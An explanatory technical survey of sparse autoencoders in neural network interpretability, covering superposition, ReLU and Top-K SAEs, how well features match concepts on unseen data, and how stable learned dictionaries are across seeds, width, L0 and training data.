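# How sparse autoencoder features represent concepts, and how to test whether they hold on unseen data

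## What a sparse autoencoder is, and when a feature represents a concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts from a large learned set. Each part is usually called a feature and corresponds to one hidden unit of the SAE. Researchers fit SAEs to language, image and biological models because many features seem to match concepts, the human categories that people have words for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give Arabic text, citations in scientific papers and the Golden Gate Bridge as examples.

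A researcher who calls a feature "the Arabic-text feature" is claiming that it is active on Arabic text and inactive on other text. Either part of this claim may be false. The claim may also hold on every example the researcher looked at but fail on new ones. Checking it requires a definition of a match between a feature and a concept, and that definition depends on what an SAE computes.

### Directions that add up

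A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an image model splits its input into patches. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token or patch, often hundreds or thousands of them, called the activation vector. Each entry in the vector is a neuron. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one thing, are common in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

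If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network encodes each property of its input as a fixed direction in the space of activation vectors, and that these directions add up:

$$x \approx s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_m v_m$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $v_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and $s_i$ is how strongly the input has that property. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a famous example from word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". The properties can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from properties to activation vector has to be linear.

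A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost-right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition means that a network uses these almost-perpendicular directions to encode more properties than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because an active property also produces a small signal along the directions of several others.

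Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in tiny networks trained to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were nearly always present, the networks stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity (each property absent four times out of five), they stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon. Superposition is useful when properties are rare because rare properties seldom interfere with each other.

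Suppose someone reads property $i$ by taking the dot product of $x$ with a vector $b_i$. The result is $\sum_j s_j \langle b_i, v_j\rangle$, so every other property that is present interferes with the reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives bounds on how many dimensions are needed to read the properties despite this interference, when at most $k$ of the $m$ properties are present at once. With an elaborate nonlinear method of reading, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. With dot products, $k^2\log m$ dimensions suffice and roughly $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. The number of properties can therefore still be exponential in the number of dimensions, but the dimensions needed grow almost quadratically with $k$ instead of linearly. Adding a bias and a threshold to the dot product, as an ordinary SAE encoder does for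 each feature, hardly changes the bound.

Their analysis also distinguishes the direction used to write a property from the direction used to read it. Suppose "cat" is written as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(0.6, 0.8)$. The vector $(1, -0.75)$ has dot product 1 with the first and 0 with the second, so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy", even though it points in a different direction from $(1, 0)$. This is a good reason for an SAE to have separate encoder and decoder weights.

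Neither hypothesis has been established. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats the millions of features that researchers extracted in 2024 from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, as direct evidence of superposition, since the model has far fewer dimensions. That inference seems hasty, because whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features it has. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

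Polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition either. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one property, the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is active for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition.

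A property also need not lie along a single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) restates superposition for properties that take up several dimensions. SAEs are built on the assumption of linearity, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### What the SAE computes

In the notation of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, an SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in three steps:

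$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = \text{Act}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives each feature a score $z_i$. The activation rule, Act, turns most of the scores into zeros, and feature $i$ is active when its activation $a_i$ is above zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results. The columns together are called the dictionary, and the number of columns is the width of the SAE, which is usually larger than the dimension of $x$.

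A ReLU SAE sets $a_i = \max(z_i, 0)$, and training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|a\|_1$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations. What people actually want to keep low is the number of active features per input, whose average is the SAE's L0. But a small change in the weights almost never changes that number, so it gives training no slope to follow, and the sum of activations has to stand in for it. The substitute has drawbacks. An SAE could lower the penalty for nothing by halving its activations and doubling its decoder columns, which is why most trainers fix the length of every column at 1. The penalty also pulls activations down when a feature is plainly present, an effect that goes by the name of shrinkage.

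Training a Top-K SAE minimises only the reconstruction error, without the penalty. Only the features with the $k$ highest scores can be active, and any of these with a negative score still gets an activation of zero. An input therefore activates at most $k$ features.

Working through a small forward pass by hand shows how the two rules differ. The input $x = (3, 1)$ has two dimensions, and the autoencoder has three features. Both $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are zero, every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ is −0.5, and the encoder and decoder share the same directions.

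| Feature | Direction | Score | ReLU activation | Top-K activation, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 − 0.5 = −3.1 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU reconstruction is $2.5\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(0,1) = (2.5, 0.5)$. Its squared error is 0.5, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds 0.3, for a loss of 0.8. The Top-K reconstruction is $(2.5, 0)$, with a squared error of 1.25. The penalty also causes shrinkage in this example. The part of the ReLU loss that depends on feature 1 is $(3 - a_1)^2 + 0.1\,a_1$, which is smallest at $a_1 = 2.95$, so even ideal weights would leave the activation below 3.

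For the input $x = (0, 1)$, the scores are −0.5, 0.5 and −1.3. Feature 2 has the same score as before, but this time the Top-K rule leaves it active. Whether a Top-K feature is active also depends on the other features' scores, so a researcher who looks only at the feature's own weights will miss this dependence.

### Where the method came from

Sparse sums were used to model images before they were applied to neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of small image patterns. They searched for patterns that minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many weights. From 16 by 16 pixel patches of ten nature scenes, they learned 192 patterns. Most were short, oriented stripes at various scales, much like the stimuli that activate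 simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals, although nothing in the objective specified stripes. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied the case where there are more patterns than dimensions, as there are in superposition.

Classical sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every input, whereas an autoencoder uses a single pass through an encoder. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) introduced the rule of keeping only the largest activations, with experiments on image sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

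A decade later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the version with the penalty to activation vectors from Pythia-70M, a small open language model. That same autumn, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one set of 4,096 features closely. They chose the plain encoder partly because a more powerful search might recover structure that the network itself cannot use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) then applied the Top-K rule to large language models.

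### From a direction to a set of inputs

A direction alone does not define a concept, although people in this field often speak of "the direction for" a concept, and a direction may be enough for steering a model. It does not determine which inputs have the concept, because that also depends on the bias and the activation function. In the example, feature 2 has direction $(0, 1)$. With ReLU and a bias of −0.5, it is active when the second entry of $x$ exceeds 0.5. With a bias of −2, the entry must exceed 2. Under Top-K with $k = 1$, the feature's score must be positive and higher than the scores of features 1 and 3.

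A feature's activation region is the set of inputs on which it is active, $N_i = \{x \in X : a_i(x) > 0\}$, where $X$ is the data. The shapes this region can take depend on the activation rule, and its shape strongly affects which concepts the feature can match.

People also name features from sets of inputs. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers show a language model some texts on which the feature has a high activation and some on which it has a low one, and ask what the high-activation texts share. To test the answer, they have a language model mark which texts in a sample fit the description, then compare the marks with the activations. This procedure doesn't use the decoder direction. A name based on the strongest examples is also a guess about the inputs that activate the feature weakly, which may look quite different.

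Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set too, namely the inputs to which it applies. They set aside the older, Platonic view that a concept exists apart from its instances, because interpretation in practice only ever deals with instances. Asking whether a feature represents a concept then means asking how well the feature's set and the concept's set overlap.

The set view makes arguments over polysemanticity somewhat less contentious. A well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. One could say it mixes two concepts. Nick Cammarata, whom Zhang and colleagues discuss, calls it a detector for one shape that cats and cars share. Both descriptions fit the same activation region and differ only in the human categories they use.

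Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect what the network does with it. Set overlap measures only prediction, so a feature could match a concept perfectly and still make no difference to the network's output.

### Counting hits, false alarms and misses

A researcher can measure how well the two sets match by counting. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labeled inputs, of which 100 belong to the concept and 80 activate the feature.

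| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the concept | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not in the concept | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that belong to the concept, or 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the feature, or 60/100 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which equals twice the hits divided by the sum of both set sizes, or 120/180 ≈ 0.67. Plain accuracy would be 94% here, but even a feature that is never active would get 90%. F1 gives no credit for the 880 inputs that lack the concept and don't activate the feature.

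A report of F1 should also include precision and recall, because features with opposite faults can have the same F1. A feature that is active on 200 inputs, including all 100 that contain the concept, has precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67. A feature with precision 1 and recall 0.5 has the same F1. The first feature is ideal for a filter that must catch every instance of the concept, but it is weak evidence that the concept is present, because only half the inputs that activate it contain the concept.

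### Detection, separation, approximation

Zhang and colleagues define three levels of match, for both single features and combinations of features. A combination counts as active only when all its features are active.

A feature detects a concept if every input in the concept activates it, apart from a set of probability zero. In other words, its recall is 1. This is a weak condition, since a feature that is active on every input detects every concept.

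Separation also requires that no other input in the data activates the feature, so recall and precision are both 1. The separation error is the probability that a randomly drawn input activates the feature without containing the concept, or contains the concept without activating the feature. In the table above, it is (20 + 40)/1,000 = 0.06.

Approximation requires the feature to match the concept across the whole space of activation vectors, not just on the data, so the feature should stay inactive in regions where no data fell. Given a probability distribution over this space, a feature approximates a concept to within $\varepsilon$ if the probability that they disagree is at most $\varepsilon$.

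Feature 2 from the worked example can separate a concept perfectly and still approximate it poorly. Suppose the activation vectors for the concept fill a disc of radius 1 around $(0, 2)$, and all the other data lie in a disc of radius 0.4 around $(3, 0)$. Under ReLU, feature 2 is active wherever the second entry exceeds 0.5, which includes all of the concept's disc and none of the other, so separation is perfect. But the input $(3, 1)$, which lies in neither disc, activated the feature in the hand calculation, and so would $(0, 1000)$. On test points spread evenly over the square from −5 to 5 on both axes, the feature is active on 45% of the square while the concept fills about 3%, so the approximation error is about 0.42. The error for the Top-K version is about 0.30, because features 1 and 3 displace feature 2 in part of the region where it is active under ReLU.

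Any such number depends on the test distribution. Zhang and colleagues note that if this distribution gives no weight to the concept's own examples, a feature that is never active gets a perfect score. They suggest mixing real data into the test distribution. If real data make up a share $\alpha$ of it, the separation error is at most the approximation error divided by $\alpha$.

Nothing in training pushes an SAE towards a good approximation. Both loss functions reward accurate reconstruction of the training data, but neither has a term for where a feature's boundary should fall outside the range of that data. Bricken and colleagues wanted, early on, a feature's description to make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including synthetic or off-distribution examples. That requirement is reasonable, but we can only find out whether a given feature meets it by testing.

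### Four kinds of unseen input

The data used to train the underlying network, the data used to train the SAE and the examples used to choose a feature can all differ, so an input can be unseen at one stage but not another. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, left tench, a freshwater fish, out of a set of ten image classes when they trained SAEs, then put the tench images back to choose features. An input counts as out-of-distribution if its kind was rare or absent in either the SAE's training data or the examples used to choose the feature. There are at least four kinds of such inputs, and how a feature should respond depends on the kind.

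Foreign inputs belong to none of the concepts under study. For a tax law feature, a foreign input could be a page of machine code or a randomly generated activation vector. The feature should stay inactive on these inputs, so the test counts how often it activates.

A concept left out of training, such as the tench, is a real category that people care about, but the SAE had no examples from which to learn a dedicated feature for it. In this case, it is a failure if the features stay inactive. The test is whether features learned from other material can identify the new concept, alone or in combination, and how much of it they cover.

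New combinations put familiar concepts together in a way the training data did not. For example, the training set may have had red cars and blue lorries but no red lorries. The features for "red" and "lorry" should both be active on a red lorry. Either might fail to activate if its boundary relied on what usually appeared alongside its concept in training. Under the Top-K rule, either can also drop out because other features score higher on that input.

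In a new domain, the concept stays the same but the text differs. Suppose someone uses restaurant reviews to choose a feature that detects complaints, then runs it on letters to a hospital. Both the complaints and the other text look different in the letters, so the feature may miss some complaints, lowering recall, and activate on text that isn't a complaint, lowering precision.

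## Choosing the dictionary: which concepts get a feature of their own

SAEs are trained without labels, and the loss has no term for particular concepts such as tax law or Arabic. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activation vectors reasonably well, and which one training produces depends on the width, the L0, the training data and even the random initial weights. Anyone who wants a feature for a particular concept therefore has to start by choosing an SAE, and some of the available SAEs won't have such a feature.

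### Why reconstruction favors separate concepts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a vocabulary game to explain why features tend towards concepts. Suppose someone looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. If their vocabulary has to be tiny, they may do better to coin the word "sidewalktree", which takes up one dictionary entry instead of two and makes the daily description shorter. But if they then see a tree in a field, they need another word, "nosidewalk", to describe it as a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Their vocabulary is now as large as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", but the description is longer.

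A small calculation shows when the separate words give a lower error. "Tree" is $(1, 0)$ and "sidewalk" is $(0, 1)$, so a scene with both is $(1, 1)$ and "sidewalktree" has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. In this example, 80% of scenes contain both, 10% only a tree and 10% only a sidewalk. The table gives the average squared error of two dictionaries with at most $k$ active directions and the best possible non-negative activations.

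| Dictionary | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| tree, sidewalk | 0.80 | 0 |
| sidewalktree, tree | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With $k = 1$, the first dictionary has to leave out half of the usual scene, so the dictionary with the compound has much lower reconstruction error. With $k = 2$, the first dictionary makes no errors, but the second still can't reconstruct a lone sidewalk, because it would have to subtract a tree from "sidewalktree", and activations can't be negative. Separate concepts therefore give lower reconstruction error here only if the SAE may use as many features as the scene has parts.

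### The uniqueness theorem

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg formalize this intuition by assuming a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly $f(x) = Az(x)$. The $M$ columns of $A$ are the directions of "atomic" concepts, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each concept is present. The strengths are nonnegative, and at most $K$ are above zero on any input. The directions must also be far enough apart that $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two different values of $z(x)$ therefore can't produce the same activation vector.

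The uniqueness theorem needs one more assumption, called richness. Every set of $K$ concepts must occur together in some possible inputs, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices can contain all those inputs. Any dictionary that meets the same distance condition and rebuilds every input exactly must then use at least $K$ features on some input. If it has fewer than $M$ columns, it must use at least $2K$ on some input. If it has $M$ columns and never uses more than $K$ features on an input, it is the original dictionary with its columns in a different order.

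This strong conclusion depends on strong premises. Real text surely doesn't contain every combination of $K$ concepts, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg remark that a reader might take so strong a result as evidence against the hypothesis. The theorem also doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than $M$ columns, which could include "sidewalktree" as well as its parts.

### The recovery principle

In practice an SAE has far fewer features than there are concepts, and it fits its data only approximately. The recovery principle, their second main theorem, covers this situation. It concerns a dictionary with $m < M$ columns and at most $K$ active features, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best that such a dictionary can achieve. The data must satisfy three conditions:

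- Each input contains exactly $K$ concepts, which is a simplification.
- Whenever one concept is present, any other given concept is absent with at least some fixed probability. If two concepts always occurred together, no method could separate them.
- The strengths of the concepts spread over their whole range, without gaps or spikes.

Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of concept $i$, the share of inputs that contain it. Rank the concepts from the most to the least prevalent and add up the prevalence of all those beyond rank $m$, which gives the tail mass $T(m)$. The dictionary recovers every concept for which

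$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

A concept is recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine above $\eta$ with the concept's direction, and some feature, with a suitable threshold, has an F1 above $\eta$ on the same data. Here $\eta$ can be any value below 1, and the constant $C$ may depend on $\eta$ but not on $m$ or $M$. A concept therefore has to outweigh, by a constant factor, the total of all the concepts too rare to fit.

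The proof first shows that when the dictionary rebuilds inputs made of a set of $K$ common concepts, some set of its features spans almost the same subspace as those concepts. Single concepts can then be isolated by finding where these subspaces intersect. For example, the subspace for "tree" and "sidewalk" and the subspace for "tree" and "lamp" share only the direction of "tree".

How many concepts the theorem covers depends on how fast prevalence falls. For a power law, $p_i = c\,i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the tail mass is about $c\,m^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, and the condition becomes

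$$i \le \left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha} m^{\,1-1/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and, generously, $C = 1$, the $\sqrt{m}$ most common concepts qualify, which is 64 concepts at a width of 4,096 and 362 at 131,072. The number grows with width, but as a share of the dictionary it falls from 1.6% to 0.3%. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. In that case the tail mass is about $c\ln(M/m)$, so even the most common concept qualifies only if $m$ is at least $M/e$, or 37% of all concepts.

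So the guarantee is weak, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge, though SAEs in their simulations recovered a much larger share of the concepts than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is useful for its prediction that common concepts should get features first and keep them as the dictionary grows, while rare concepts get theirs later.

### Tests across width and training data

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this prediction on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained Top-K SAEs on the embeddings of 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072 and $k$ rising from 32 to 128. They matched two features if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, and allowed each feature only one partner. They counted a feature of the 4,096-wide SAE as persistent if it had a match in all five wider SAEs.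 By this measure, 72.6% of features persisted for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. When they compared activations instead, requiring a correlation of 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More prevalent features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

The test across training data used SAEs with 16,384 features, each trained on one of five collections: all the datasets, those built from Wikipedia, those not built from it, and two random groups. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, had a match rate of at most 15%, with a median of 1%. They are a weak baseline, because components with similar variance can rotate among themselves when the data change slightly. Still, their low match rate makes it unlikely that similar data alone explain the overlap between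 SAEs.

The threshold may also be too loose. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost never that close, so chance doesn't explain the matches. But "sidewalktree" has a cosine of 0.71 with "tree", so it would count as a match. And 70% of 4,096 features is fewer than 3,000, so the result doesn't explain what the other 128,000 features of the widest SAE are. They also didn't test the activation vectors inside text-generating models, where most people use SAEs.

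### Different seeds, different features

Training an SAE twice with different random seeds, which changes only the initial weights, is a more direct test of whether it finds the network's concepts and not just one convenient set of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximise the average cosine, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared in Pythia-160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 features.

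The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features seem to represent sensible concepts. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activation space, but not a universal list of what the network represents.

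This contradicts the recovery principle less than it first seems to. The principle implies stability only for the most prevalent concepts, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the features shared by all nine SAEs tended to include the most frequently active ones, though some frequent features were orphans. They found less overlap in wider SAEs, but the share of features that overlap can fall while their number grows, as in the power-law example. The tests also differ. A feature of a small SAE can match any of up to 131,072 features in the widest one, whereas for two SAEs of equal width, the rare features must match as well. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match, which the comparison of decoder directions did not.

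Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a plausible account of the rest. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2 and counted, for each feature, how many of the other runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but most features had one in nearly every run and a smaller group had one in almost none. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and tended to respond to surface forms such as fragments of words. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

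Yet the unstable features together spanned a subspace that was much the same from run to run, though the individual features pointed in different directions within it. So the activations do contain something reproducible there, but a single feature from that subspace is a poor candidate for a concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After some further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

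Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect wider SAEs with the right $k$ to recover more and more of a single underlying list of features, while Paulo and Belrose see SAEs diverging with scale. The evidence supports a stable core of common features, but it doesn't yet show that the rare ones will also become stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% agreement between seeds for an SAE with 15 features, but the stability of such small dictionaries doesn't help to resolve the disagreement.

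### Archetypal SAEs

Another way to get the same features every time is to restrict where decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each direction as a weighted average of real data. They first condense the activation vectors to 32,000 cluster centers, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then write the dictionary, with one direction per row, as

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

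The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so every row of $WC$ is a weighted average of data points. The term $\Lambda$ allows small departures from these averages, up to a fixed size. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

On DINOv2, an image model, the method raised stability from 0.542 for a Top-K SAE to 0.927, measured as the average cosine between the directions of two runs after the best possible pairing. The share of variance explained barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.3%. The method also did better on collages of four objects, where the experimenters knew the right answer. The best single feature for each object classified images with 94% accuracy, against 81% for Top-K.

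Part of the measured stability may come from how the runs are initialized. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix, so runs with the same cluster centers also start from the same directions. Directions within one dictionary are also much more alike than with Top-K. Coherence, a measure of how nearly directions in the dictionary coincide, was 0.973, against 0.728 for Top-K. Fel and colleagues tested only image models, so it is unknown whether the method would help with text. Stability also doesn't show that the learned features are right, since an SAE that learned "sidewalktree" on every run would get a perfect score.

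### How common a concept has to be

The clearest evidence on which concepts get a feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which trained ReLU SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the three SAEs, 2%, 35% and 65% of the features respectively were dead, meaning that they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. This left the largest SAE with about 12 million live features.

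"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested whether a concept had its own feature by giving the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them.

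Frequency explained much of the pattern in which concepts got a feature. Templeton and colleagues counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in a stand-in for the training data, using 100 to 200 names per category. For each SAE, they found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a feature. This threshold was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live features, or roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE and one in a million for the smallest.

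These thresholds look much better than the recovery principle guarantees. They are about what one would expect if the most frequent concepts got features first and frequency followed Zipf's law, a connection Templeton and colleagues offer only as speculation. The rule comes from single-word names in one model and relies on descriptions of the features, so it doesn't show how well the features covered their concepts. A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together pick out New York City.

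### Setting L0

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that there can be a right value for L0, the average number of features active per input, and that a lower value spoils the features. Many people instead treat L0 as a matter of taste, since sparser SAEs are easier to read and denser ones are more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated artificial activation vectors from known concepts so that they could compare each learned direction with the true one. In the simplest case, five concepts were each present 40% of the time, so an input contained two on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. When one concept tended to occur with the other four, its direction was added to the features for those four, and when it tended to occur without them, its direction was subtracted.

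This happens because a compound reconstructs better when too few features are active, as in the $k = 1$ column of the table above. In a larger test with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that below the true L0 the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever training starts. This undermines the common practice of ranking SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which would reject the correct dictionary.

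Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but in the experiments with 50 concepts it left many features correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every feature. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to the right value during training worked, but starting low and raising it didn't fully undo the damage.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether a single value exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the average absolute cosine between all pairs of the $h$ decoder directions $d_i$:

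$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Features that mix in the same concepts point in more similar directions, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ should rise when L0 is wrong. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b with a BatchTopK rule, which applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs instead of each one, $c_{\text{dec}}$ began to climb steeply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few features performed best near the same point. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. For Gemma, the curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so the measure is better at detecting an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one.

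Raising L0 to avoid compounds can make features less stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds at higher $k$, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found the same in Pythia-70m. Of 8,192 features, about 64% had a match in both of two other runs at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3% at $k = 256$, where most of the features were hardly ever active. Choosing L0 for stability alone would therefore favor a low value, which might produce compounds that recur across seeds. The right L0 presumably also differs between models, so the figure of 200 is no guide for a network as small as Pythia-70m.

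### Choosing the training data

If frequency decides which concepts get a feature, it could be their frequency in the SAE's training data or in the network's. Experiments with the SAEs for Claude couldn't distinguish the two, because the SAEs were trained on text that resembled the model's own training data. Kissane and colleagues (2024) partly answer the question in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, using Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. The two SAEs were otherwise alike, with 32,768 features and 400 million training tokens each.

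The model's refusal direction is the average activation vector at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. This direction was rebuilt from the features that differed most between the two kinds of request. It took more than 32 features from the SAE trained on the Pile to do better than a single feature from the SAE trained on chat data. That chat SAE feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top feature of the Pile SAE often responded to the end of the assistant's answers, and the second to line breaks, frequently in text about chemistry.

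The problem would have been hard to spot from a general quality score, since the Pile SAE explained 75% of the variance on chat data and the chat SAE 81%. An SAE trained on chat data using the base model's activations, from before chat training, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on the chat model's activations. The SAE's training data thus mattered more than the version of the network. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset, on one small model, so the exact size of the gap may depend partly on the random seed.

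### Before adopting an SAE

It makes sense to first estimate how often the concept occurs in the SAE's training data or in similar text. Suppose it occurs once in 5 million tokens and the SAE has 65,000 live features. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, concepts rarer than about one in 65,000 probably lack a feature of their own, and this one is almost 80 times rarer than that. A wider SAE or one trained on more relevant text is then a better use of effort than a long search. The count should include only live features, since the nominal width of the largest Claude SAE was almost three times its number of live features.

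An SAE can get a good reconstruction score with too little training data, so the amount of data has to be checked separately. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of a BatchTopK SAE's features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. At 50 million tokens, still only 29% matched. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues recommend testing reproducibility whenever individual features matter.

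The practical test for L0 is to compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for several SAEs of the same layer and width, and to avoid those where the curve of $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0 is steep. A single value means little. Where labels exist, a second guide is how well a few features predict them.

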